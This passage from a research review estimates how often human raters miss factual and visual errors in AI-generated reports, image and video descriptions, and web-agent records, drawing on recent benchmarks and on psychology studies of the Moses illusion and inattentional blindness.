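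In a second set of 169 comparisons, PhD-level annotators penalised answers whose citation numbers did not match the reference list. A reader can spot that mismatch without opening the cited sources. The annotators in both datasets had access to those sources, but their votes don't show how often they used them.

### When people do open the cited page

Checking a claim against one cited page is a much narrower task than judging a whole answer. In *DEER*, a test for systems that write deep research reports, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) had two evaluators independently judge whether the cited source clearly supported each of 100 claims. For instance, a page that gives a laboratory efficiency of 46.2% for a solar cell supports the claim that such cells have exceeded 45%. The evaluators, who both had a master's degree or similar experience in the subject, did not have to survey the literature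 or ask whether the page itself was right. Their agreement was high, with a kappa of 0.80.

The two evaluators' high agreement is again weak evidence that they caught the errors, and here there were few to catch. In the final labels, 82 claims were supported and only 5 were not. An evaluator who accepted every claim unread would have matched 94% of these labels. With only five errors, each additional miss would raise the miss rate by 20 percentage points. The labels also came from the evaluators themselves, who settled their disagreements by discussion. Han and colleagues recognised the imbalance and altered some supported claims to make them false, but they used these to test language models, not the evaluators.

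Their work also shows why a reader may not know which source to open. In the reports they examined, 37.5% of the claims that needed outside evidence had no citation of their own and relied on one attached to another sentence, sometimes in an earlier section. A rater who checked only sentences with citations would miss these claims.

There is little direct evidence on how often people open the right page and then fail to find the passage. Language models have this difficulty. GPT-5 mini's F1 score for verifying claims was about 92% when Han and colleagues gave it whole pages, but fell to 87% when they gave it only the passages that a search tool had picked out.

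There is some evidence that people misjudge whether a passage is sufficient to support a claim. For SciFact, a 2020 dataset, annotators judged scientific claims against the abstracts of research papers. Huang and colleagues ran their own automatic checker on 188 of these claims, and it disagreed with the human label on 29. They reviewed the 29 and concluded that the abstract did not justify the label in 12 of them. That is 6% of the 188 labels, not counting any errors among those the checker agreed with. One of the 12 claims was that the gene CHEK2 "is not associated with breast cancer", which SciFact labels as supported. The abstract reports no convincing link for common variants of the gene. It also reports that carriers of a rare mutation had about 2.3 times the odds of breast cancer, although the margin of error just included no effect. Evidence about common variants can't support a claim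 about the whole gene, and the annotators could have seen this by reading the short abstract.

### When experts have to find the evidence themselves

The main experiment in *DeepFact* gave people a much harder job. Huang and colleagues recruited PhD students who had published as first authors in their field, in subjects such as control theory, public health and education. Each student wrote six research questions in their own specialty. Three AI systems answered with reports, and each student chose the three reports they felt most confident about checking. The final test set has 15 reports, which implies only five students. They earned about $30 an hour on average and knew that full payment depended on passing hidden tests.

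The hidden tests were claims with known answers, which made up 25% of the items. The researchers aimed for one supported claim to every four unsupported ones. They made the unsupported claims by editing real sentences from the reports. One edit swapped the names credited with two findings. Another changed "one ARG per 1,000 bacterial cells" (an ARG is an antibiotic resistance gene) to one per 300. A third changed perseverance from one factor in learners' listening scores to the primary factor.

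The experts judged 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly, despite reporting high confidence. How poor that score is depends on how the labels were counted. Experts could mark a claim as supported, contradictory or inconclusive, where inconclusive means that the evidence neither establishes nor refutes the claim. Huang and colleagues merged the last two labels into "unsupported" when they scored automatic checkers. They don't say outright that they did the same for the experts, but that is the most natural reading, because they built only two kinds of hidden claim, supported and unsupported.

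On that reading, someone who rejected every hidden claim without reading it would have scored 80% under the intended ratio. The test set actually has 143 hidden claims, 120 of them with planted errors, so rejecting them all would have scored 83.9%. The experts scored far lower. But if all three labels counted separately, some of their mistakes could be errors they caught but put in the wrong category.

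The experts may have had some skill even though they scored lower than they would have by rejecting every claim. They got about 56 of the 143 hidden claims wrong. Only 23 of the hidden claims were supported, so at most 23 of the mistakes were false alarms, and the experts must have missed between 33 and 56 of the 120 planted errors, or 28% to 47%. If they missed 56, they raised no false alarms, and their problem was a high threshold for rejecting claims. If they missed only 33, they rejected every supported claim, which would mean they couldn't tell supported claims from unsupported ones. The published accuracy isn't enough to tell where in this range they fell. They also had no reason to expect so many errors, since only about 41% of all the claims in the test set were unsupported.

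Disagreement about definitions can't explain much of the result. About a month after the annotation, the researchers showed the experts the hidden claims and explained how they had made them. The experts then confirmed 99.3% of the answers.

It is less clear how many of the misses came from poor reading. The experts had to check claims against the wider literature as well as the sources a report cited, and a single difficult claim could take hours. An expert who missed the swapped authors may have misread the two papers or never opened them. In two of the three planted errors that Huang and colleagues print, the edited sentence also lacks the original's link, although this may be an accident of presentation. The 60.8% therefore measures searching and reading together, as does the score in Jain and colleagues' study.

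### Settling disputes between people and models

In 2024, Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google introduced SAFE, which uses a language model to break an answer into single facts, send a series of queries to Google Search for each one, and judge it from the snippets that come back. They ran SAFE on about 16,000 facts that crowd annotators had already labelled, and its labels matched theirs on 72%. The researchers then looked up the answers for 100 of the disagreements themselves and decided that SAFE was right in 76.

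The annotators had worked from Wikipedia, while SAFE and the researchers who settled the disputes could search the whole web. An annotator who correctly found no support in Wikipedia could therefore be marked wrong because SAFE had found support elsewhere. The researchers had also built SAFE, so the result doesn't show that the model was better at reading evidence.

SAFE did much worse on deep research reports. In tests by Huang and colleagues, a GPT-4.1 version was 55.9% accurate and recognised only 40.6% of the supported claims. The evidence for such claims is often spread across a document, so a short snippet rarely contains it. The system also tends to reject whatever it can't confirm.

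Huang and colleagues let the human experts settle the disputes instead. Their procedure, Audit-then-Score, starts with the experts' own labels. An AI checker then judges every claim and submits evidence and reasons for any verdict that differs from the recorded label. The expert compares these with the reasons already on record and changes the label only if the new case is stronger. They ran three audits, each with a stronger checker, and used GPT-5 in the last. Accuracy on the hidden claims rose from 60.8% after the initial labelling to 80.4%, 85.3% and 90.9% after the successive audits.

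Huang and colleagues also broke down what happened to the hidden claims when an expert audited a checker. The totals match the first audit.

| Expert at first | AI checker | Expert after the audit | Share of hidden claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 44.8% |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 22.4% |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 5.6% |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 13.3% |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 2.8% |
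| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 11.2% |

The checker alone was right about 73% of the time, so the expert and the checker together did better than either alone. Experts changed their minds in four out of five cases where they had been wrong and the checker was right, and they kept their original judgment about as often when they had been right and the checker was wrong. It seems that experts who struggled to find the evidence could judge it fairly well once somebody showed it to them.

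Nobody reviewed the claims that both had got wrong, which was also true in the re-audits of older datasets. A better checker could still challenge those claims in a later round.

The experiment had no comparison group of experts who rechecked their labels without a model, so some of the improvement may have come from a second look at the same claims. Experts had to check 621 claims at the start, then 361, 247 and 182 in the three audits, which together took about a third of their total time. After the first audit, the experts still scored below the 83.9% they would have reached by rejecting every claim, and they passed that score only after the second.

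## What do people overlook when they compare a description with an image or video?

When a model describes a picture, all the evidence is in front of the rater from the start. The rater still has to find the part of the picture that bears on each phrase, and nobody can search a picture by keyword. Suppose a model describes a photograph of the footbridge at Harrow Lock:

> Three people in yellow jackets are leaning on the left-hand rail. Below them a barge is moored beside a sign that reads "Deep water".

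These two sentences contain about ten details, and the rater has to look somewhere new for nearly every one. They have to count the people, look at each jacket, work out which rail is on the left, check the water for a barge, look for its ropes and read the sign. With a written source, the rater could jump to the word "barge" and read the sentence around it.

A written source also lets the rater compare its wording with the claim's, as with "two of its four cables" and "all four cables". With a picture, raters have to put what they see into words themselves, and there is often more than one fair way to do it. For example, one rater might call a garment a jacket and another might call it a coat.

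### The kinds of visual error

Mickus and colleagues gave their annotators a short list of error types with examples. The table below follows that list, except that it separates wrong spatial relations from wrong attributes, which they grouped together as things that are in the picture but misdescribed.

| Error | Example | What the rater has to inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Invented object | "A dog nearby", when there is no dog | The whole picture |
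| Wrong attribute | A blue shirt described as green | One object |
| Wrong count | "Three people", when there are two | Every person, including any who are partly hidden |
| Misread text | A "50% OFF" sign reported as "30% OFF" | Each character on the sign |
| Wrong spatial relation | A cup said to be on the table when someone is holding it | Two objects and how they are placed |

Before rejecting an invented object, a rater must search the whole image or video, including the shadows and the background, just as they must read a whole document before rejecting a claim it never mentions.

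The error types overlap. If a model writes "bus" and the picture shows a van, the model may have misdescribed the van or invented a bus, and annotators often disagreed about which label to use. These disagreements don't affect the miss rate, because either label means the annotator caught the error.

*HalDec-Bench* (Saito, Shinoda and colleagues, 2026) uses a finer list of error types, which separates an object's location from the direction it faces and from its relation to other objects. Saying that a man is riding a horse when he is standing beside it is an error of relation, and saying that a person faces left when they face right is an error of direction. For many of the models tested, wrong attributes were the most common type of error.

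### Errors that people planted on purpose

Mickus and colleagues wanted to know whether researchers could test automatic detectors on errors written by people instead of errors made by models. Their dataset, SHEEP, has 20,000 answers to questions about photographs, in Chinese, English, French and Italian. Three annotators judged almost every answer. Five models wrote 18,400 of the answers. The other 1,600 are 400 answers that people wrote with a deliberate error in each, plus translations into the other three languages, which the team made by machine and then corrected.

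The photographs were difficult. Some came from a collection designed to provoke hallucinations, with confusing images and questions based on false premises. Others showed unusual things, such as a three-legged cat.

Each writer had to include a single type of error in an answer, and the annotator had to be able to find it from the image without a web search. The instructions also suggested hiding errors in background objects, spatial relations or remarks that had little to do with the question, so an annotator who looked only at the main subject could miss them.

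Annotators highlighted any words that the image did not support. Sometimes they highlighted nothing in an answer with a planted error, and Mickus and colleagues describe this as one of the two main ways in which annotators departed from the writers' labels. The published agreement scores put a lower limit on how often it happened. For the yes-or-no question of whether an answer contains any error, the researchers used a version of Krippendorff's alpha that assumes both verdicts are equally likely by chance:

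α = 1 − 2D

Here D is the share of annotator pairs who disagreed. For planted errors, α was 0.57, so D was 0.215. When three annotators split two to one, two of the three pairs disagree, so the annotators split on 0.215 ÷ ⅔, or about 32%, of answers. In each of those answers at least one annotator marked nothing, so at least 11% of all individual verdicts on planted errors were misses.

The true miss rate is probably higher than 11%. That figure is based on the assumptions that only one annotator missed the error whenever the three split, and that every error was caught by at least one of them. Annotators who highlighted a harmless phrase but overlooked the planted mistake are also counted as having caught it. If two annotators had missed the error in every split, the rate would be about 21%, not counting errors that all three missed.

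Mickus and colleagues say such disagreement is to be expected, because what counts as a hallucination is often subjective. They also say there are limits to how subtle a judgement one can expect from annotators, which comes closer to saying that annotators missed the unmarked errors.

Subjectivity must explain some of the missed errors. People can reasonably differ over whether a shirt is blue or green, or whether a description infers too much from someone's expression. But the writers aimed to divide their errors evenly among four types, so roughly half should have been wrong counts or misread text. These leave little room for reasonable disagreement, for example over whether a picture contains two elephants or three.

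Annotators split on about 44% of randomly chosen model answers, compared with 32% for planted errors, which suggests that the planted errors were clearer than usual. Many of the extra splits may come from borderline claims in the models' answers, which nobody had judged true or false beforehand. Writers planted errors they had already decided were false, and they had to make the mistakes visible. Most of the planted errors that annotators didn't mark therefore look more like misses than differences of opinion, although some may have been less visible than the writers thought.

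The 11% shouldn't be treated as a general figure for people checking images. Every planted item contained an error, the photographs were unusual, and agreement varied among the four groups of annotators. On the models' answers, agreement ranged from 0.32 in French to 0.50 in Chinese.

Counting highlighted passages would be even less reliable. When a model wrote that a black sheep was grazing, all three annotators marked this as made up. One highlighted the entire answer, another highlighted two passages, and the third highlighted four. Counting passages would therefore give one, two and four errors for the same problem.

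### What 97% correct labels leave out

Saito and colleagues chose their annotators more carefully. They tried out five people on 100 images, reviewed all the annotations, and gave further work only to those who met their standard. They then checked each batch of about 200 images and sent back any that fell short. Annotators judged one sentence at a time as correct, incorrect or unknown. "Unknown" covered things too small to make out and things a picture can't show, such as a smell. The researchers excluded sentences marked "unknown" from their tests.

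The resulting dataset has about 104,300 sentences. Most come from models' descriptions of photographs, and some are prompts paired with the images that other models generated from them. The researchers inspected the labels for 100 randomly chosen images, covering 539 sentences, and found that 97% were correct. This is much better than the agreement in SHEEP would suggest. The sentences were shorter than whole answers, the annotators had passed a trial, and they could label the hardest cases "unknown".

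But the 97% accuracy figure doesn't separate misses from false alarms. About 16 of the 539 labels were wrong, and Saito and colleagues don't report how many of those were errors that the annotators had accepted. In the full dataset, 16.1% of sentences are labeled "incorrect". If the 3% of labels that were wrong were all misses, the true share of incorrect sentences would be 19.1%, and the annotators would have missed 3 out of every 19.1, or about 16%. If they were all false alarms, the miss rate would be zero, and a mix of the two would put it somewhere in between.

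The range widens for better models because they make fewer errors. The annotators rejected only 6.5% of GPT-5's sentences. If 3% of the labels on all of GPT-5's sentences were also wrong, and every wrong label marked an error as correct, the annotators would have missed nearly a third of GPT-5's errors.

Missed errors were more likely than false alarms to survive the labeling process. The researchers reviewed a sentence themselves if one trusted annotator or any two annotators called it incorrect, because they considered hallucinations harder to identify reliably than correct statements. Sentences that every annotator accepted went through only the general checks on each batch and the final inspection, where the researchers could have overlooked the same subtle errors as the annotators.

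Some evidence suggests that better models' errors are also harder to see, though it comes from automatic detectors. Saito and colleagues had detectors score each sentence for correctness, then measured how often a correct sentence scored higher than an incorrect one, where guessing gives 50%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored the correct sentence higher 85.2% of the time on captions by ShareGPT, an older model that made errors in 26.6% of its sentences, and 75.8% of the time on captions by GPT-5. The researchers conclude that stronger models make subtler mistakes.

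Mistakes in the human labels could cause part of the same drop. Suppose annotators wrongly reject 1% of correct sentences, whichever model wrote them. About 3% of the ShareGPT sentences labelled incorrect would then actually be correct, compared with about 14% of GPT-5's, because GPT-5 made so few real errors. Even a perfect detector would therefore appear to do worse on GPT-5. The researchers reviewed rejected sentences, which should have removed many of these mistaken rejections, so subtler errors are still more likely to be the main cause.

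Detectors were also poor at noticing wrong directions and wrong counts. The study compares only the detectors by error type, so it doesn't show whether people find these errors hard to notice too.

### When the description runs to hundreds of words

Raters who judge 97% of sentences correctly would still make at least one mistake in most long descriptions. *PerceptionRubrics* (Wei, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,038 crowded images, including web pages, charts and street scenes, each with a reference caption. The captions average 770 words, and the longest has 3,461. At about 17 words per sentence, which is typical of HalDec-Bench, an average caption has about 45 sentences. If raters judged each sentence correctly 97% of the time, and their mistakes were independent, they would get all 45 right in only about a quarter of captions of that length.

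Three models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Seed 1.8, drafted the captions. Each model described the image, then ranked and rewrote the others' descriptions for up to two rounds. If the models did not agree unanimously on the best caption, the researchers discarded the image. Human annotators checked and corrected the remaining captions.

The annotators found the drafts surprisingly good and had little restructuring to do. Their difficulties lay in staying vigilant and in checking fine details, especially where the image was blurred, badly lit or partly blocked. Wei and colleagues describe three kinds of error that kept recurring:

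- A model took the dust thrown up by a racing car's wheels for part of the car's bodywork.
- A model placed a pig outside its pen when it was standing in the doorway.
- Models filled shadowy or blurred areas with specific objects that weren't there.

A rater could glance at the pig, see that it was not inside the pen, and move on, because the description is wrong only about exactly where the pig stood. The racing car is harder in another way, because the dust is in the picture, attached to the right part of the car, and the description gets only its material wrong.

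These remarks describe what annotators found difficult, but they don't include a miss rate. The examples are all errors that somebody caught, and errors that everyone missed may be of a different kind.

The consensus procedure may also have made the remaining errors harder to find. If one model had placed the pig in the doorway and another outside the pen, their disagreement would have drawn attention to the error. Wei and colleagues removed many such cases by discarding images on which the models failed to agree, so a larger share of the remaining mistakes were ones on which all three models agreed. It isn't clear how thoroughly people then looked for these mistakes. Wei and colleagues call the human check "lightweight" in their main account of the method and meticulous in the appendix.

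When an area was unclear, the annotators zoomed in. If they could then recognise the object, they described it, and otherwise they deleted the claim. This removes some invented details but also leaves out things that may have been there. It only works if the annotator notices that the area is unclear.

### Checking a description of a video

A rater can't see a whole video at once, and a description can name the right events in the wrong order. Cen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight*, estimate that properly describing a five-second clip can take more than ten minutes and hundreds of words, since it may show several people entering and leaving while the camera moves. Their own captions run to 200–400 words.

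Some errors come from confusing a person's own left and right with the left and right of the frame. When a person faces the camera, their left hand appears on the right of the frame, so a caption that calls it "his right hand" can seem correct to a rater. The same confusion occurs with movement, since a man facing the camera who steps to his own left moves towards the right of the frame. Raters also overlook small movements of a handheld camera and accept the claim that it is still.

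Cen and colleagues designed a procedure called CHAI to catch such errors. It divides the work as follows:

1. Annotators label visual features that are easy to forget, such as camera shake and changes of focus.
2. A model uses these labels to draft a caption.
3. An expert compares the draft with the video and writes a critique, which explains what is wrong or missing and how to fix it.
4. The model rewrites the caption, and the expert revises the critique until the new caption is accurate.
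5. Another expert reviews the critique and the final caption, and corrects any errors that remain.

The experts came from a pool of more than 600 applicants with experience in fields such as film-making and motion design. The applicants took six exams covering over 150 videos, and about 3%, or roughly 20 people, passed. They then had a month of paid training, and those promoted to captioning first studied expert critiques of 100 reference captions.

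Annotators earned a bonus when the reviewer found no errors in their caption. Reviewers earned a bonus for each valid correction, so they had a reason to keep looking even when a caption seemed fine. Annotators could see the corrections and appeal to the researchers, a rule meant to discourage reviewers from inventing errors.

According to Cen and colleagues, this produced more accurate and better-written captions than the older practice of having people edit captions by hand, and took less effort. In a preliminary study, annotators found the division of labour faster and less mentally demanding. The researchers suggest that people can focus more on looking when they don't also have to write. The annotators in Wei and colleagues' project also had less writing to do, yet still reported trouble staying vigilant. One difference is that in CHAI, people recorded easily missed features before the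 model drafted anything, so somebody had already looked at the video without a finished description to agree with.

Even so, Cen and colleagues added the reviewer because both people and models still overlooked fine details of space and motion. To test whether the review helped, they trained the same kind of model on different versions of the critiques. In one test, the trained model saw a video with either the draft or corrected caption and scored how well the caption matched. It was right if it scored the corrected caption higher, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

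| Critiques used in training | Accuracy at preferring the corrected caption |
|---|---|
| Experts' critiques after the second review | 89.8% |
| Experts' critiques before the second review | 73.1% |
| Reviewed critiques with the fixes removed, leaving only the complaints | 67.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro's critiques, written with the video | 62.0% |
| Reviewed critiques with a needed correction deleted | 56.6% |
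| Reviewed critiques with a false correction put in | 47.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro's critiques, written without the video | 44.5% |

With the second review, the trained model's wrong choices fell from about 27% to 10%. This is indirect evidence that well-trained, well-motivated experts left reviewers a lot to fix. It doesn't show how many errors the experts missed, because a reviewer could also improve a critique by removing a false correction or explaining a fix more clearly.

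Deleting a needed correction imitates a miss more directly, and it reduced accuracy almost to the level of guessing. Adding a false correction, which imitates a false alarm, reduced accuracy even further. Gemini 2.5 Pro introduced both kinds of fault by design, so the results show what happens when such faults are widespread, and real experts may leave far fewer. The test captions also came from the full procedure with its second review, which gave an advantage to a model trained on reviewed critiques because its training data was more like the test.

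Spatial details were no harder than the others for the fully trained model. It preferred the corrected caption 91.2% of the time for spatial descriptions and 88.1% for camera work. People's trouble with left and right may come more from switching between two viewpoints than from how much information the video contains.

Cen and colleagues also had their best annotators examine eight earlier video datasets, including some with captions that people had written or corrected. They found invented objects, confused details and events in the wrong order. These are useful examples but a poor basis for a miss rate, because the examiners had spent months learning detailed rules that the earlier annotators had never seen. Under those rules, for instance, a "bird's-eye view" has to look straight down, so using the phrase for any high viewpoint counts as a mistake, though many people would call it ordinary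 English.

### Checking what an AI agent saw on a screen

Some AI agents operate a web browser for the user, and the record of their work is a long series of screenshots. To judge whether an agent succeeded, a rater has to compare its account with the screenshots. The decisive detail may appear only briefly, in the middle of the task.

*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to find the best men's face wash according to one of two magazines and buy it on Amazon. The page showed the brand as Cardon, but the agent recorded it as "Caron". A person could easily miss the dropped letter. The researchers' automatic verifier caught it by comparing the agent's notes with the screenshots.

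Outside annotators practised on 10 examples with known answers, then judged 106 attempts by an agent called Fara-7B to carry out tasks on websites. At least two annotators judged each attempt. They gave their own verdicts first, then saw the verifier's verdict and scores and said whether they agreed. They changed 16.6% of their verdicts on whether the task had succeeded, nearly always from success to failure, after the verifier flagged a problem they had missed.

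The 16.6% is a share of all verdicts, so it understates how many failures the annotators had accepted. The verifier had rejected 62% of the attempts the annotators first called successful, and 35% of those they still called successful afterwards. Together, the three figures imply that the annotators initially accepted about 40% of attempts and later reversed about four in ten of those acceptances. Judged by their own final verdicts, they had at first missed roughly a fifth of the failures.

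This estimate depends on the annotators' final verdicts being right. No comparison group took a second look without the verifier, and some annotators may have abandoned a sound judgement because of a confident explanation. Success is also partly a matter of opinion when an agent does nearly what the user asked. Two annotators judging success independently had a kappa of only 0.53 to 0.57. Some of the missed failures came from agents that saw the page correctly but reasoned badly about it.

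Rosset and colleagues found a similar problem in expert labels from another project, AgentRewardBench. They re-examined 30 attempts that the experts had labeled successful and judged that 8 (27%) had failed. Some of the 8 may have failed only under Rosset and colleagues' own rules, which count an unrequested purchase, such as a warranty added to an order, as a failure even if the agent also bought the right product.

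## Why does an error in plain view go unnoticed?

In one RAGTruth answer, a model changed a plaintiff's name from Joe Doe to John Doe. The annotators had both names on the screen but did not mark the change. They had the knowledge and evidence to catch it, so either they never compared the two names or they compared them and missed the difference. Since at least the 1960s, psychologists have studied how people make such comparisons, mostly with single sentences and very simple pictures.

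### Comparing a sentence with a picture

In 1972, Clark and Chase timed people as they judged sentences such as "Star isn't above plus" against a picture of the two symbols. Their abstract, reprinted by Psychology Software Tools, divides the task into four stages. A person encodes the sentence, encodes the picture in the same form, compares the two, and responds. The stages happen one after another, so the total response time is the sum of their times.

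Just and Carpenter (1975), in *Comparative studies of comprehension*, give a more exact account of how a reader compares a sentence with a picture. In their model, the reader represents "It's true that the dots are red" as two parts, a colour for the dots and a marker for whether the sentence affirms or denies that colour. The reader compares each part with the picture. If the dots are red, both parts match, and the reader answers "true" after two comparisons. If the dots are black, the first comparison fails. The reader notes the mismatch, switches the answer to "false" and starts again, making three comparisons in all. "It isn't true that the dots are red" takes seven comparisons when the dots are black.

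The model predicts that response time rises in a straight line:

T = T₀ + s × m

Here T₀ is the time for the simplest true sentence, m is the number of comparisons beyond the first two, and s is the time each one takes. In English, s was about 200 milliseconds, so a sentence that needed seven comparisons took roughly a second longer than one that needed two. Just and Carpenter then tested 12 native speakers of Chinese and found that s was 210 milliseconds. These participants made mistakes on only 4.7% of trials, but they made more on the sentences that took longer.

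People are very good at checking a sentence against a picture, partly because the experiments removed most of what makes rating hard. *Sentence-picture verification models as theories of sentence comprehension*, a critique of this work, argues that the models describe at best how people verify sentences they have already understood. The picture was also simple, with 16 dots of a single colour. A rater with a street scene or a long article has to find the relevant part before comparing it with the claim. People may also differ in how they make the comparison. In *Individual Differences in the Verification of Sentence-Picture Relationships*, MacLeod, Hunt and Mathews (1978) fitted the model to each of 70 students separately and found that the students fell into two groups.

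In this research, people viewed pictures containing a large group of dots and a small one. Those who had read "many of the dots" looked mainly at the large group, and those who had read "a few" looked mainly at the small one. If raters do the same with a photograph, they will look at whatever the description mentions. A rater who reads "three people on the bridge" may find three people and stop looking, missing a fourth behind a post.

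### When a near match is good enough

The comparison model assumes that the reader compares every part properly. But when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, most people answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's. Erickson and Mattson first demonstrated this effect, called the Moses illusion, in 1981. They asked four such questions and warned people that some questions might be faulty. People still answered 52.3% of the faulty questions as if nothing were wrong, according to *Moses and the Ark* (Büttner, 2002), which tabulates results from that study and the next two decades. The Conversation gives 80% for the original study, probably for the ark question alone.

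Erickson and Mattson also had people judge statements true or false instead of answering questions, which is closer to a rater's task, and the miss rate fell to 26.5%. The miss rate also depends on how closely the wrong name is related to the right one. In a Dutch experiment in Büttner's table, people accepted 29% of statements with a closely related wrong name and 16% of those with a more distant one. Not knowing the right answer explains few of the misses. *Moses illusions, fast and slow* (Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys, 2025) cites an experiment in which leaving out the questions whose true answer people didn't know lowered the miss rate only from 54% to 52%.

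*Partial matching in the Moses illusion* (Kamas, Reder and Ayers, 1996) reviews evidence against three possible explanations. People don't seem to notice the error and politely ignore it. If they did, they should find it easy to report errors when asked to, but they were slower and less accurate at this than at answering the question the experimenter evidently meant. They don't seem to skip the wrong word either. When researchers timed each word, people spent at least as long on the wrong one when they missed the error as when they caught it. They also don't seem to forget the correct fact, because studying it beforehand did not help them catch more errors.

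Kamas and colleagues favour partial matching as the explanation. The reader checks whether a word overlaps enough with what they remember, and moves on once it does. Readers can miss the error when a question about the ark names Moses instead of Noah because both are figures from the Bible, but they would notice if it named Nixon.

In their first experiment, Kamas and colleagues found that people overlook errors even after studying the correct facts and being told to expect faulty questions. They had 27 students study sentences such as "Noah took two animals of each kind on the ark", then answer questions about the same facts, replying "can't say" to any faulty question. The students still missed between 24% and 33% of the errors. They missed the fewest when they had studied the fact with the key name in capitals (NOAH), and the most when the answer had been in capitals (TWO). The capitals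 made no significant difference to sensitivity, the students' ability to tell faulty questions from sound ones. Kamas and colleagues therefore conclude that the capitals changed the students' criterion, or how ready they were to call any question faulty. But the change in criterion was not quite significant either, and the experiment had too few students to show whether sensitivity or the criterion had changed.

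People catch fewer errors when they have to do another task at the same time. In another experiment by the same team, students who only had to look for faulty questions caught 62% of them, but those who also had to answer the sound ones caught 40%. Raters often have other tasks too. The SummEval experts, who labeled many flawed summaries as consistent, also scored coherence, fluency and relevance while checking for consistency.

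All these people were comparing a sentence with their memory, whereas a rater can look at the source. A 1993 study by Barton and Sanford, also in Büttner's table, partly addresses this difference. People read a short passage and then said where the survivors should be buried. About 60% noticed the problem. When the question was about "the surviving dead", only 23% did, even though the phrase contradicts itself and nobody needs memory or a source to see it. In one version of the question, 80% noticed when the accident was a bicycle crash and 26% when it was a plane crash, presumably because burials fit a plane crash so well.

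Readers in that study seem to have judged words by how well they suited the topic. A rater who does the same with the passage about Harrow Lock will accept "rust in all four cables", because the passage mentions both rust and four cables. This is an inference from the study, though a small one. A rater can still avoid the illusion by finding the relevant sentence in the source, which participants in the Moses experiments could not do.

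Trying harder helps people notice errors, but they still miss some. In a Dutch experiment, people told to focus on accuracy accepted 18.3% of the faulty questions, compared with 32.9% for those told to balance accuracy and speed. *Memory and the Moses illusion* (Bottoms, Eslick and Marsh, 2010) found that people are also better at catching errors when errors are common. People can sometimes spot an error without thinking slowly. Beucler and colleagues made people give a first answer under time pressure while doing a second task, then let them reconsider for as long as they liked. Some people caught the error at once. Those who missed it were less confident than they were on sound questions, even in their rushed first answer. If raters are like this, their doubts could help identify some of the errors they accept.

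### Looking at something without seeing it

People can also look straight at something and fail to see it because their attention is on another task, an effect called inattentional blindness. In the best-known demonstration, by Simons and Chabris, people counted the passes in a basketball game, and many did not notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through the scene.

*Error and discrepancy in radiology* describes a similar experiment that Drew and colleagues ran in 2013. Twenty-four experienced radiologists searched five CT scans for lung nodules, small growths that can be a sign of cancer. Each scan was a stack of 100 to 500 images with about ten nodules. In the last scan, a picture of a gorilla faded in and out over five images, close to a nodule. The gorilla was 48 times the size of the average nodule. Twenty of the 24 radiologists did not report it, although they spent an average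 of 5.8 seconds on the images that contained it. Eye tracking showed that 12 of the 20 had looked directly at it.

The eye tracking is the most useful part for anyone who supervises raters. Software can record that a rater opened the source, scrolled to the right paragraph and stayed there for six seconds, but the rater may still not have taken in what the paragraph says.

The gorilla is an imperfect comparison for a hallucination, however, because it was unrelated to the radiologists' task. They were looking for small bright spots, and the gorilla was large, dark and medically irrelevant. Raters are looking for errors, so any error is more relevant to their task than the gorilla was to the radiologists'. A closer comparison is a real medical finding that the radiologist wasn't asked about. *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, a review, found five papers on the effect in radiology, some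 of which used clinically relevant objects such as a large breast mass. Similarly, a rater who concentrates on names and dates might overlook a wrong direction or a missing "not".

Evidence is mixed on whether expertise helps people notice what they aren't looking for. Radiologists did slightly better than novices in Drew's experiment, since none of the novices saw the gorilla, and skilled basketball players notice the gorilla in the original video more often than beginners do. But *The invisible 800-pound gorilla* reports that expertise can increase inattentional blindness. Radiologists also train to detect findings outside the main purpose of a scan, and may have specific search strategies for them, according to *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception*.

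A radiologist who notices one abnormality can become less likely to notice others in the same image, which radiologists call satisfaction of search. They may stop searching, as the name suggests, or they may keep searching but remain distracted by the first finding. They may also start to demand stronger evidence before reporting another abnormality. In that case they can still see abnormalities as well as before but report fewer of them, so researchers have to count false alarms as well as misses to distinguish this from a decline in detection ability.

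### How long does a full check take?

Not every miss needs a psychological explanation. Sometimes the rater has too little time to check everything. Take a 400-word description of a photograph that contains 60 checkable details, and allow five seconds to read each one, find the right part of the picture and decide:

60 details × 5 seconds = 300 seconds, or five minutes

Five seconds per detail is a modest assumption. People in the Chinese experiment needed two or three seconds for a single sentence about 16 dots, with nothing to search for. At the laboratory rate of 0.2 seconds per comparison, and two comparisons per detail, the comparisons would take only 24 of the 300 seconds. Reading and looking would take nearly all the rest. Sixty details is also a low estimate. The caption about the footbridge at Harrow Lock had about ten details in 24 words. At that density, 400 words would take almost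 14 minutes to check.

A rater with only two minutes can check 24 of the 60 details. If they accept the other 36 without checking them and errors are spread evenly, they will miss 60% of the errors, even if they judge every detail they check correctly. They can do better by choosing to check the details that look doubtful, but partial matching limits how much that helps because plausible errors don't look doubtful.

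Published rates of work vary widely. *DreamRealm* (Cui, Chai and colleagues, 2026) reports that 12 professional annotators checked whether edited images supported the answers given about them at a rate of 500 samples per annotator-hour, or 7.2 seconds each. The annotation service charges by the sample, so it earns more per hour when annotators work faster.

Nobody could read a 400-word description in 7.2 seconds, let alone check it, but many of these answers are only a word or a number. One question asks for the size of a red block, and the answer is "Large". If checking one such detail takes five seconds, as assumed, 7.2 seconds is enough. It may be too short for some of the counting questions, which make up about 40% of the approved items, because counting a crowd takes longer than counting three vases.

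Other parts of the procedure reduced the risk of missed errors. An automatic verifier screened the edits first, annotators discarded anything they were unsure of, and reviewers rechecked the approved items in groups. Fewer than a third of the successfully edited images ended up in the dataset, so the annotators probably weren't approving everything, although some images were removed as duplicates. Cui and colleagues did not measure how many errors the annotators missed, so the pace alone doesn't show that the checking was poor.

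Long descriptions take much more effort to check. The captions in *PerceptionRubrics* average 770 words. Under the same assumptions as before, each would contain about 115 details and take nearly ten minutes to check, so one person would need about four working weeks to check all 1,038 captions once. Cen and colleagues similarly estimate that describing a five-second video takes more than ten minutes. Raters who are paid for one minute per caption can only spot-check it, even if the instructions ask for more.

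### Do raters of model output make the same mistakes?

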